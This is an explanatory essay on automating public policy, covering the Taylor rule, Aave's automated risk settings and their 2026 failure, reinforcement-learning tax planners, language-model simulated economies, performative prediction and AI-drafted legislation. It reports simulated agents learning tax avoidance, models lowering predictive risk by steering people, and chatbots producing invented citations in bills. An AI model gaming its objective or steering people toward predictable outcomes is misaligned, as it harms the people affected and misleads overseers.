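Taylor did not want central banks to follow the formula mechanically, and they don't. One reason is that two of its inputs, the output gap and the neutral rate, can't be observed. Economists estimate the output gap and often revise their estimates years later. If the gap in the example turns out to have been −1, the rule gives 6.5%. If the neutral rate was 0.5% instead of 2% as well, the rule gives 5%. The formula can produce anything from 5% to 7.5% for the same economy, depending on estimates that reasonable economists dispute.

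Another reason is that the formula has no term for a failing bank or a pandemic. In a deep slump, it can also give a rate too low for a central bank to set. With no inflation and output 6% below its sustainable level, the rule gives −2%, but a central bank can't cut far below zero because savers would hold cash. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 2015 that monetary policy should be systematic but not automatic. That year, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve publish a rule and explain any departure from it. Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, opposed the bill, which never became law.

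Taylor argued that the Federal Reserve kept rates well below his rule from 2003 to 2005, which helped inflate the housing bubble. Discretion can lead to mistakes, and a published rule makes them easier to spot. The Federal Reserve now prints the results of several such formulas in its reports to Congress, but its committee still votes on rates. This level 1 arrangement keeps some of the benefit of a formula and leaves the decision with the committee.

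### A lending protocol that let software set the terms

Private finance has gone further than central banks. Aave is a lending protocol, a set of programs that takes deposits and makes loans on blockchains (shared digital ledgers). Chaos Labs, the company that manages Aave's risk, says the protocol grew to more than $26 billion. Borrowers put up crypto-assets as collateral. If the collateral's value falls too close to the size of the loan, outsiders can repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation. Holders of Aave's token vote on how the protocol works.

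They handed over control in stages. At first, each change to a setting took four teams and an average of 96 hours, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Later, the risk manager could change some settings within limits without a vote. Goverland, a site that tracks such votes, lists an early limit of 20% on changes to debt ceilings, with at least three days between changes. In November 2025, token holders backed a general system for automatic changes, described in Chaos Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents*. A program outside the blockchain calculates a new setting. A small program on the blockchain, called an agent although it is not an AI agent, checks the size and timing of the change and applies it. The token holders can withdraw its permission, but nobody has to approve each change.

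The failure came on 10 March 2026 and involved wstETH, a token whose value in another token, stETH, creeps upward as it earns interest. To stop manipulators from inflating its price, Aave caps the exchange rate between the two. It calculates the cap from a reference rate, the date of that rate, and a maximum speed of growth. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains what went wrong:

1. The stored reference rate was 1.1572, and the software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the correct rate from seven days earlier.
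2. A safety limit allowed an increase of only 3% every three days, so the rate rose to 1.1919.
3. No matching limit applied to the date, which moved to seven days earlier as planned.
4. Aave added seven days of growth to a rate that was far too low and arrived at a cap of about 1.1939, some 2.85% below the market.

Aave now undervalued the collateral, and 34 accounts that had borrowed close to their limits lost some of it to liquidation. Liquidators gained roughly 499 ether, worth about $1 million at the prices implied by the liquidation figures. That gain is a better measure of the damage than the combined loss of $26 million described in The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026), because most of the $26 million in liquidated collateral paid off the borrowers' own debts. Aave recovered about 141 ether and planned to compensate the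 borrowers with that and money from its treasury.

The safety limit worked exactly as designed but still contributed to the failure, because it restrained one number and not the other. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* had recommended this agent because settings that stay unchanged for long periods drift away from the market. That same drift contributed to the failure. The reference rate had been unchanged for over a year, and the resulting gap was too large for the agent to close in one step.

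LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by Aave's second risk manager, notes that this was the agent's first update and that simulating it beforehand would have caught the error. LlamaRisk also could not inspect the code that had calculated the change. Two weeks earlier, it had documented another automatic setting that was meant to raise borrowing costs under stress but lowered them instead. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility but called the failure a narrow edge case after thousands of safe updates. It also explained that an automatic stop would be difficult to add because the cap sometimes has to fall below the market rate, which someone may have manipulated.

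Chaos Labs left in April 2026 over a wider disagreement about how to manage risk. Its transition plan switched off most of the automatic settings, and people took over. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs now have to sign each change they make under their delegated powers, although LlamaRisk intends to automate again with new software.

Aave resembles a government in that it applies general settings to many people, its voters delegate power to specialists, and a contractor's secret code can end up determining what the voters thought they had controlled. But borrowers choose to join and can leave after repaying their loans. Voting power depends on token holdings, so one large holder can outvote a thousand small ones. Most importantly, everyone's interests in Aave are financial, so money can make up for most mistakes. But a family that loses its housing benefit for two months may lose its home, and a later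 payment won't get it back. Aave's experience is therefore good evidence about how to engineer automatic limits, but weak evidence about whether the public would accept them.

### Self-driving laws

All of these systems change a few numbers or stop and start one activity. Two law professors, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, propose something similar for law in general. They begin with the choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a 30 mph speed limit, is clear but fits some situations badly. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, can fit any situation, but a driver may not learn what it required until a court decides the case.

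Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would enact a general goal, and machines would translate it into a vast number of simple commands, which they call micro-directives. A driver passing a school on a wet evening might see a limit of 22 mph on the dashboard, then 35 mph a minute later on an empty road. In a 2016 article, they called such laws "self-driving". The I-66 toll already works this way on a small scale, turning one goal into a new price every six minutes.

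The attraction is real. People would know what the law required before they acted, and the law would fit their circumstances. The main replies concern what the machine needs in order to produce the command:

- It needs an exact goal. "Reasonable care" lets judges balance safety against speed case by case, while software needs the weight on each in advance. A defender can answer that this brings a hidden trade-off into the open, but only if lawmakers set the weight themselves and publish it.
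- It needs detailed data about each person's situation. A limit that takes account of a driver's eyesight and tiredness requires someone to monitor both.
- It needs people to comply with commands that, like the diesel threshold of 43, may change before anyone can object to them.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale objects more broadly that legal judgement often calls for a person who can explain a decision and answer for it. This matters little for a motorway speed limit but a great deal for a standard such as "the best interests of the child", where the parties usually disagree about what those interests are.

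### Five conditions, and a hard case

The successful systems share features that suggest when automatic adjustment works. The list of these features is only a guide, because it comes from a handful of cases.

1. People broadly agree on the aim. Few pensioners object to benefits that keep up with prices, while central bankers argue about how much unemployment a fall in inflation is worth.
2. The system can measure a quantity close to that aim. Speed is a good measure of congestion, but nobody can measure the output gap directly.
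3. Feedback arrives quickly. Virginia could see within minutes whether a price had worked, and late data can make a closed-loop policy overshoot. Indexation can manage with yearly data because it isn't trying to steer prices.
4. The limits are narrow. A trading halt can only pause trading. The I-66 toll has no maximum price, which helps to explain why it causes so much more anger, although it applies only to certain lanes.
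5. Reversal is cheap. China dropped its trading halts overnight, and Aave could repay its borrowers.

Asylum rules are a hard test for policies that adjust themselves. Suppose a government let software change which nationalities go through a faster procedure, based on arrivals and the backlog of cases. A 2024 European Union law already sends applicants into an accelerated procedure if authorities across the Union grant protection to 20% or fewer of the applicants from their country. Officials still examine each claim, and the law has exceptions for countries where conditions have changed.

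Voters disagree about the system's aim. Some want it to protect everyone who is in danger, others want fewer arrivals, and most want some of both. The backlog is easy to measure, but the worst mistakes are hard to detect. If an official wrongly refuses a woman protection and she is imprisoned after her return, her imprisonment will probably never appear in the data, and the software will record a case closed on time. Appeals reveal some errors, but often only after months or years.

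Applying the rule can also change the rate it depends on. If a nationality's success rate falls from 21% to 19%, its applicants move to the faster procedure, where they have less time to find documents and a lawyer, and the rate might then drop to 15%. That drop would make the move look justified, even though the applicants' need for protection hadn't changed.

Limits would help less than they do on a road. International law forbids a state to return refugees to persecution, but someone has to apply that standard to each person's evidence, and software can't enforce it by keeping a number between 40 and 60. Reversing a decision can't help a person who has already been deported to the people she fled. A government could still automate smaller settings in the same system, such as the number of interview slots at each office or a weekly food allowance that rises with prices. Those settings meet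 most of the conditions, and a mistake in either would cost some money or cause a few weeks' delay.

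## Can a system learn good policy from data, and does it stay good once people respond?

People wrote the formulas that adjust pensions and tolls, but software can also search for a policy by trying many versions, scoring each against an objective, and keeping the changes that raise the score. Researchers have done this for taxes and for schemes that share out money, mostly in simulation because no government would test so many policies on its citizens. The software has found some policies that are good by its designers' standards, but it is much less clear that they would suit a real country. Even a policy learned from real people can fail once people react to it.

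### A tax planner in a toy economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known system of this kind. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually favours the ones that score well. Simulated workers learn how to earn money under whatever taxes they face, while a simulated planner learns which taxes produce the best outcome for society. Each side's best strategy changes as the other learns. To keep training stable, the researchers introduced taxes gradually and exposed the workers to random rates before the planner began to optimise.

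The main test world is a grid on which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Some are better builders than others. A run lasts ten tax years. The planner sets new rates at the start of each year and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Each worker learns to maximise its utility:

*u = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L*

Here *C* is the worker's coins, *L* is the labour it has done, and *η* (eta) sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The planner maximises social welfare, measured either as the average of these utilities, with more weight on workers who earn less, or as equality multiplied by productivity.

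The researchers compared the planner's taxes with no tax at all, with a simplified version of American federal rates, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. His formula gives the marginal rate, the tax on the next dollar a person earns, at income *z*:

*rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)*

*G* is the value society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than *z*. The number *a* is larger when few people earn far more than *z*. The tax rate depends heavily on the elasticity, *e*, which measures how much income shrinks when tax takes more of it. With *G* at 0 and *a* at 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 43%, while an elasticity of 3 gives 18%.

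In a simple economy that met the assumptions of Saez's formula, the planner learned nearly the same taxes as the formula gives, which was a good check on the method. In the building world with four workers, the planner beat the formula by 8% on weighted utility and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was fair to Saez because the researchers used the elasticity that made his formula perform best, about 3. Estimating the elasticity from the workers' incomes and taxes, as an economist would with real records, gave only 0.87. Much of the gap arises because the formula treats people's choices as independent. In the simulation, when the tax on the best builder rose, it bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the gatherers earned less, although the tax never applied to them.

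The workers also learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to. Those with high incomes shifted work between years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. They did not do this under the American rates, which rise steadily with income. The planner's schedule made this avoidance possible because its rates were highest in the middle brackets and lower above them, but it still scored best overall.

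Researchers have since used this toy economy to test newer methods, as in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), but the limits of the original work remain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's lead depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on workers responding only through the modelled actions. A real builder can also hire an accountant, take payment in cash, emigrate, or vote against the government. The planner trained on about a billion samples of experience, while a country has only one history to learn from. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for use as real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), likewise did not endorse using its policies in practice.

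### Letting the players vote

Zheng and colleagues had to define welfare before their planner could maximise it. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind used votes as the objective instead.

In their game, four people receive coins in each round and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee shares it out. If the referee splits it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. One player always receives ten coins a round, and the other three receive equal amounts, from two to ten coins each.

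The researchers used three familiar ways of sharing as baselines. The "strict egalitarian" referee splits the fund equally. The "libertarian" referee returns to each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The "liberal egalitarian" referee pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a poor player who gives one coin out of two receives the same payout as a rich player who gives five out of ten.

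The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the sharing rule that won the most votes from these imitation players. New human players tried the learned rule and one of the baselines, with real money at stake, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. In the most unequal games, the learned and liberal egalitarian rules were statistically tied. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but paid almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins.

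It also beat human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3% of a new group preferred the software's rule. The most instructive contest was against a second rule, learned with the same search method but trained on perfectly rational simulated players instead of imitations of real people. The second rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one, but the rich player stopped contributing and everyone lost. The rule trained on imitations of real people won 57.2% of the vote.

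This is good evidence that software can find a popular rule for a small, well-defined problem. But the players were four strangers who spent about half an hour together and could not leave the game, form a party or pass money to their children. Koster and colleagues said that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should put policies into effect.

### Workers made of language models

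Language models let researchers simulate people with opinions. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small model from Meta's Llama family to simulate 100 workers. They drew the workers' earning power from American census data and gave each one a short biography. One is a 32-year-old start-up founder who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and a planner running on the same model reads summaries of the results and proposes new tax rates.

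Under the seven American tax brackets, the planner's taxes raised measured welfare 93% above its level under the actual federal rates of 2024. A search through similar schedules, which the researchers use as their Saez baseline, reached 114%. The Saez schedules did better in both of the paper's direct comparisons, although its abstract claims an improvement over Saez. The 93% is also hard to interpret because the workers, played by language models, lost utility whenever they judged their taxes unsatisfactory. The researchers made this penalty large enough for one badly set bracket to halve a worker's utility. A good part of the gain may therefore come from the workers' stated satisfaction with their taxes.

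*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to real data. Its simulated households imitate American families in spending surveys from 2014 to 2018, and the researchers tuned the rest of the economy to official statistics. Starting from 2014, the simulation tracked the level of American output in 2020–2024 with a typical error of about 2.5%, although it missed the 2020 slump. A language model that could try out tax policies in this simulator achieved 8.9% higher GDP than one that chose taxes directly, and 10.3% higher in a simulated epidemic.

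That GDP is simulated too, so the result mostly shows that practice in a simulator helps with a simulated test. To be useful for policy, the model has to predict how households change when their circumstances do, and it was weak at this. It scored 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for working hours, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing the average change for everyone. Mi and colleagues also acknowledge that "counterfactual responses have no observed ground truth", meaning that nobody can observe what would have happened under a tax the country never had.

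Language models used as a simulated population may also respond to policy differently from people. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 AI agents. When they gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each, the agents spent only 3–4% of it over the next two weeks, while people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. When tourist arrivals rose twelvefold, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages barely moved and the agents changed only 0.3% of menu prices. Replacing the underlying language model changed every outcome measured. A finance ministry that tested a stimulus payment in this simulation would conclude that the payment did almost nothing, and it might reach a different conclusion with another model.

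### Why more data doesn't settle the matter

A government that distrusts simulation could let software learn from real events. But events that occur together in the data may not cause one another. Suppose a city bans older diesel vehicles on days when the pollution forecast is high. Hospital admissions will be higher on those days because the air is worse. Software that only compares days with and without a ban will associate bans with more admissions, and may recommend dropping them. Ten more years of the same data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

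The city could get a better estimate by comparing days with forecasts of 49 and 51 micrograms, when the air is almost the same but only the 51-microgram days have a ban. It could also toss a coin to decide whether to impose a ban on each day with a forecast between 45 and 55. Either method can show what a ban does near the current threshold, though on some days the city would knowingly choose the less promising option. Neither method is much help in predicting the effects of a permanent ban, because people treat an occasional nuisance differently from one they expect to last.

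In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised economists for predicting the effects of new policies with equations estimated from past behaviour. He argued that people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy can change the equations themselves. The standard example is the old finding that unemployment was low when inflation was high. If a government tries to raise employment by keeping inflation permanently higher, workers come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages, so the inflation remains without the extra jobs.

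Zheng and colleagues say their system escapes the Lucas critique because its simulated workers adapt to every new tax. That is true inside the simulation, where programmers specified what the workers want. For a real population, someone must first infer from past behaviour what people want and expect, and the critique applies to that step. The households in *Economic World Model* are modelled on families who lived under the policies of 2014–2018, so their reactions to a very different tax system are a guess.

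In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made a related observation about attempts to control the money supply. A statistical relationship tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a simpler form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Sometimes this happens without anyone trying to cheat. For example, schools judged on reading scores may spend more time on reading and less on music. Sometimes the people being regulated game the measure by improving the number without improving what it stands for.

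Mexico City introduced a real version of the diesel ban in 1989, keeping most cars off the road one weekday a week according to the last digit of the number plate. Some households bought a second car with a different digit, often an old and dirty one. The economist Lucas Davis later found no evidence that the programme had improved the air. Manufacturers can game rules too. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted, which regulators exposed in 2015. Software that admitted vehicles to a city based on their official test results would have let these cars in.

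Some responses to a policy are the ones it was meant to produce, as when a plumber replaces his old van with an electric one. But if he instead buys a second old van with permitted plates, the city's cameras may record the same result, one fewer banned vehicle in the centre. O'Reilly's answer was to rewrite the rules as fast as people find ways around them, though that process may never end.

### When a prediction changes what it predicts

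*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which the cycle of retraining and response ends. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A traffic app that reports a clear road can send enough drivers there to fill it.

The worry is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that people's responses to published economic forecasts would make those forecasts wrong. In the 1950s, however, other economists showed that if people's response changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes when published.

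Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to models that learn. Let *θ* (theta) stand for a model's settings, and let *Z* be one observation, such as a borrower's details and whether she repaid. The loss, *ℓ(Z; θ)*, measures how badly the model did on that observation. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the observations come from a fixed source. Here they come from *D(θ)*, the pattern of data that appears once people are living with the model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

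*PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)*

*E* means the average. Because *θ* appears twice, the model can lower the risk either by fitting people's behaviour better or by pushing people into behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

Most organisations deal with changing behaviour by retraining. They collect data produced under the current settings, find the settings that fit those data best, and repeat. Whether this settles down depends on three quantities:

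- The sensitivity, *ε* (epsilon), limits how much the data change when the settings do. Formally, the distance between *D(θ)* and *D(θ′)* is never more than *ε* times the distance between *θ* and *θ′*. The distance between two patterns of data is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other, counting how much has to move and how far.
- The strong convexity, *γ* (gamma), is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is a bowl with the best settings at the bottom, a large *γ* means steep sides and a clear lowest point.
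- The smoothness, *β* (beta), limits how fast the slope of the bowl can change when the data or the settings change. A small *β* means that slightly different data can't tilt the bowl very much.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε < γ / β*

At a stable point, retraining produces the same settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most *εβ/γ*, where *ε* measures how responsive people are. If *γ* is 1, *β* is 2 and *ε* is 0.3, that factor is 0.6, and after five rounds less than 8% of the original distance remains. If people are twice as responsive, the factor is 1.2, and retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge.

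Retraining can then cycle without ever settling. Suppose an app predicts congestion on a scale from 0 to 1. If it predicts less than 0.5, everyone takes the road and congestion is 1. If it predicts 0.5 or more, everyone avoids the road and congestion is 0. An app that always predicts yesterday's congestion will alternate between 1 and 0 and be completely wrong every day. No stable prediction exists, because drivers' behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5.

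The theorem shows what matters, but a government could rarely check its conditions. Nobody knows *ε* for a new policy in advance. A neural network's loss usually isn't bowl-shaped, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still converge under somewhat different assumptions. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long people have dealt with it. But taxpayers who have spent five years learning how the system works won't behave as they did in the first year.

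### A stable policy can still be a bad one

Convergence is easy to mistake for success, and an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. A lender serves equal numbers of restaurants and laundries. Without the lender's influence, 70% of the restaurants and 30% of the laundries would fail. The lender charges a business more if it predicts a failure rate above 50%, and the higher charge raises the actual rate by a fifth of the excess. Businesses with predictions below 50% pay less, which lowers their failure rate by a fifth of the shortfall.

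The lender begins by predicting that 70% of restaurants will fail. Because of its charges, 74% do. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% fail. The prediction and the failure rate soon settle at 75%. The prediction is then exactly right, and the lender has no reason in the data to change it, but the restaurants are worse off than they would have been without it. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

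Minimising performative risk wouldn't help the restaurants either. With squared error as the loss, the lender gets the lowest risk by predicting that 83% of them will fail, although only 77% then do. Exaggerating lowers the risk because it pushes the two groups' failure rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when the rates are more extreme. The lender becomes more accurate by moving failures from the laundries to the restaurants, and the total number of failures stays the same.

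Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal settings lie close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. Both terms refer to predictive loss, so neither measures whether the restaurants deserved to survive. A government that checks only whether its forecasts came true could also miss harm those forecasts caused. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can pass a demanding test of calibration (roughly, that events predicted at 75% happen 75% of the time) and still have the highest possible performative risk.

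### A toll that reads old data

Even a policy with a sensible target and a correct formula can fail if the data arrive late. Suppose a city wants 1,000 cars an hour on a road. Each period, software changes the toll by *k* times the gap between measured traffic and the target, and each extra dollar keeps *b* cars away. If *e* is the number of cars above the target, the toll rises by *k × e* and traffic falls by *b × k × e*. The next gap is therefore

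*next e = (1 − kb) × e*

If *b* is 100 cars per dollar and *k* is 1.2 cents per car, then *kb* is 1.2 and each gap is −0.2 times the previous one. If traffic starts at 1,100, the toll goes up by $1.20 and 120 drivers stay away, leaving 980 cars. The toll then drops by 24 cents and traffic rises to 1,004. The software overshoots by less each time, and the gap would shrink toward zero for any *kb* between 0 and 2.

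Now suppose the software receives its traffic counts one period late. It changes the toll in response to the gap before last:

*next e = current e − kb × previous e*

Nothing else has changed, and traffic has been steady at 1,100 before the software starts.

| Period | Cars per hour, current data | Cars per hour, data one period old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 980 | 980 |
| 2 | 1,004 | 860 |
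| 3 | 999 | 884 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,052 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,191 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 745 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1,333 |

In period 2 the software raises the toll again although the road is already below its target, because it is still responding to the earlier count of 1,100. Later it keeps cutting the toll after the road has filled up. If each gap is *λ* (lambda) times the one before, the formula becomes *λ² − λ + kb = 0*. When *kb* is more than a quarter, the solutions are complex numbers whose size is the square root of *kb*, so traffic swings up and down. When *kb* is 1.2, that size is about 1.095, so the swings grow by almost 10% a period. They die out only if *kb* is below 1.

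The city can fix this by reacting less strongly. Halving *k* brings *kb* down to 0.6, and the swings shrink by more than a fifth each period. But to choose a safe *k*, the city has to know *b*, which depends on the drivers. If it sets *k* when a dollar deters 80 cars, *kb* is 0.96 and the system is barely stable. If a new railway line then gives drivers an alternative, a dollar may deter 100 cars, which would raise *kb* to 1.2 and cause the same software to make the traffic worse.

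People can also be slow to respond to a policy, even when the data arrive quickly. In *LLM Economist*, a planner that changed taxes every 8 steps reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, while one that changed them every 128 steps reached 90%, because the workers needed about 120 steps to adjust. Drivers on I-66 respond to a new toll within minutes, but a family may take years to respond to a housing subsidy by moving, having children or changing jobs. Software that adjusted the subsidy every month would mostly react to decisions people had made under earlier rules.

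### Whose loss counts for how much

Better data and an algorithm that gives more weight to long-term results would solve some of these problems, but they can't determine how much one group's loss should count against another group's gain. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, Saez's taxes always scored higher than the American ones on weighted utility, but the American taxes often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The simulated people and their skills were the same, so which tax was better depended on the researchers' choice of formula.

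Whether a toll looks worthwhile can depend on how much weight each person's dollar gets. Suppose a rush-hour charge saves 1,000 office workers time worth $6 each, and costs 500 cleaners $4 each because they can't start work at another hour. The gains are $6,000 and the losses $2,000, so the toll looks worthwhile if every dollar counts equally. Karten and colleagues weight people by the inverse of their income. If the office workers earn $100,000 and the cleaners $25,000, each cleaner's dollar counts four times as much as an office worker's. The losses become $8,000, and the toll looks harmful. Gains and losses are equal when a cleaner's dollar counts three times as much.

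The $6 already includes a weight. Analysts often value an hour of a person's time by what they earn, so an hour saved for an office worker counts for more than an hour saved for a cleaner. A city could therefore announce that it treats everyone equally and still favour the better paid in its data.

Majority voting avoids the need to put a number on each person's interests, but it counts a mild preference as much as a desperate need. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. In a small demonstration in *LLM Economist*, three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

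Supporters of automation reasonably reply that people can set the weights beforehand. The British Treasury has long given departments a way to count a pound as worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. A legislature could vote on such weights, publish them and require the software to use them. That would make the trade-off public and stop the software from quietly favouring whichever group complains most.

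The reply works best when officials can foresee who will gain and lose. The council in the toll example can set a weight for low incomes, but it may not think of the carer who crosses the toll line four times a day until she turns up at a meeting. People also judge weights partly by their results. A councillor who agreed to a weight of 2 may change her mind after seeing how it affects the cleaners, and it is hard to get that revised judgment from her in advance.

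Weights also change with governments. In 2023 the White House allowed American agencies to give extra weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes when assessing regulations. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025. Software using weights from the 2023 guidance would have kept applying them until someone with the authority to change them remembered to do so.

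## Can language models be relied on to draft rules and put them into force?

Software that sets a toll or a tax rate only has to produce a number. A system that made new rules would have to write correct legal text, give true reasons for it, and stay within its authority. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. The hypothetical city's diesel order could be flawlessly drafted but rest on a study that doesn't exist. It could also be well drafted and well justified but cover a street the council had never authorized the software to regulate.

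The evidence so far supports using language models to write first drafts and find mistakes, but not to enact rules that nobody has checked.

### What drafting lawyers find in AI-written bills

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs the lawyers who draft bills for members of the US House of Representatives. In August 2026 Politico reported, based on interviews with eight current and former officials, that congressional staff and outside groups were using ChatGPT and Claude to write legislation, which the office then had to fix. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. A person who had advised the office on the technology said its lawyers spent more time fixing AI-drafted bills than they would need to write them from scratch.

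A drafting lawyer normally starts by asking what the bill is for, who should benefit and who will enforce it. A chatbot's draft looks finished, which makes it hard to notice the questions that nobody has answered. The lawyer has to work out which oddities the representative wanted and which ones the model introduced, and still has to check every reference.

Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions wrong terms, incorrect citations and missed details. In legislation, small faults of this kind can change who gets money or who breaks the law:

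- An invented citation refers to a law or section that doesn't exist. It may look right because the model has copied the usual form of a citation.
- A broken cross-reference points to a real section that no longer does the job. If an amendment inserts a new section 4, the old section 4 becomes section 5, and a penalty "under section 4" may now apply to the wrong people.
- An undefined term leaves the reader to guess. If a bill gives money to every "State" without defining the word, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., may or may not qualify.
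- Unintended scope means that the text covers more or less than its sponsor wanted. A $1,000 tax credit cuts a person's tax by up to $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 22% only $220. A drafter who confuses the two has changed the policy.

The complaint about repair time is one anonymous person's judgement, and Politico's report doesn't appear to include a timed comparison. The complaint also concerns general-purpose chatbots, often used by people who don't draft laws for a living. A model connected to an up-to-date database of statutes might do better. The office was under strain anyway, having prepared 30,494 bills in the last full Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. That would be about 390 for each of its present 78 attorneys. More than half of them have less than ten years' service, so the office relies on fairly inexperienced staff to catch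 mistakes that look like competent work.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes impressive results from language models on bar exams and in private law, which includes contracts, but finds that commercial models are still limited at drafting legislation. One likely reason is that an amending bill changes a few words inside a much larger body of law, so its effect depends on text the model may not have access to, whereas a contract can define most of what it needs within the document.

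### Tests on easier tasks

Few published studies test whether models can draft a working statute. Most relevant trials cover related tasks, such as summarising a bill, which should be easier because the text already exists.

The Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress, tested six models over two years by having them summarize about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). That rate is far too low for a system meant to publish without an editor, but the summaries may still have been useful as first drafts, since one wrong date could be enough to fail. The trial also began when models were much weaker than they are now. The service plans to test five current products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in the 2027 fiscal year.

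In the meantime, the Congressional Research Service is using AI for smaller jobs. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a hearing that staff had broken bill summarising into separate steps, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. She thought AI could help a lot with one of the first steps, which is identifying the bills about to reach the floor so that analysts can work on those.

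New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, also got better results from smaller tasks. In 2025 it tested whether a model could write explanatory notes, the plain-language summaries that accompany a bill and describe each clause. Catalyst, the company that built the prototype, reports in *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI* that the model struggled with whole bills, especially long and complex ones, but did much better with one clause at a time. Ordinary software split up the bill and found the parts of existing law that the bill would change, and the model only wrote the summaries.

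The team tried models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The larger models wrote better notes, but people were more likely to trust them too much. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries* also reports that the larger models' mistakes were harder to catch. The team chose a small model, trained it further on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation, and let drafters compare several versions of each note.

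Catalyst describes "measurable improvements", but Apolitical reports that nobody measured time savings or other outcomes. An official suggested that halving the writing time would count as success, but that was a goal rather than a result. The trial is still useful evidence about how to divide the work. However, explanatory notes don't bind anyone, so a bad one may mislead readers, whereas a bad clause can cost people money even if they never read it. When the clauses themselves are drafted one at a time, each can be correct on its own and still contradict another, so someone still has to read the whole bill.

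Offices can submit even short texts without reading them carefully. FedScoop reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna said in June 2026 that "most staff" use AI, after her office submitted an amendment summary containing the words "Claude responded".

### Estonia's missing casino tax

People make expensive drafting mistakes too. In December 2025, Estonia's parliament passed a law meant to lower its tax on online gambling gradually from 6% to 4%. The law applied the tax only to "games of skill" and left out games of chance, so online casinos owed none of this tax from 1 January 2026.

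ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup* reports how the words "skill games" ended up in the bill, according to Tanel Tein, who led work on it. The finance ministry added them in a September comment, a November correction removed them, and the version for the second reading, which parliament approved, included them again. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, blamed parliament and said the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval.

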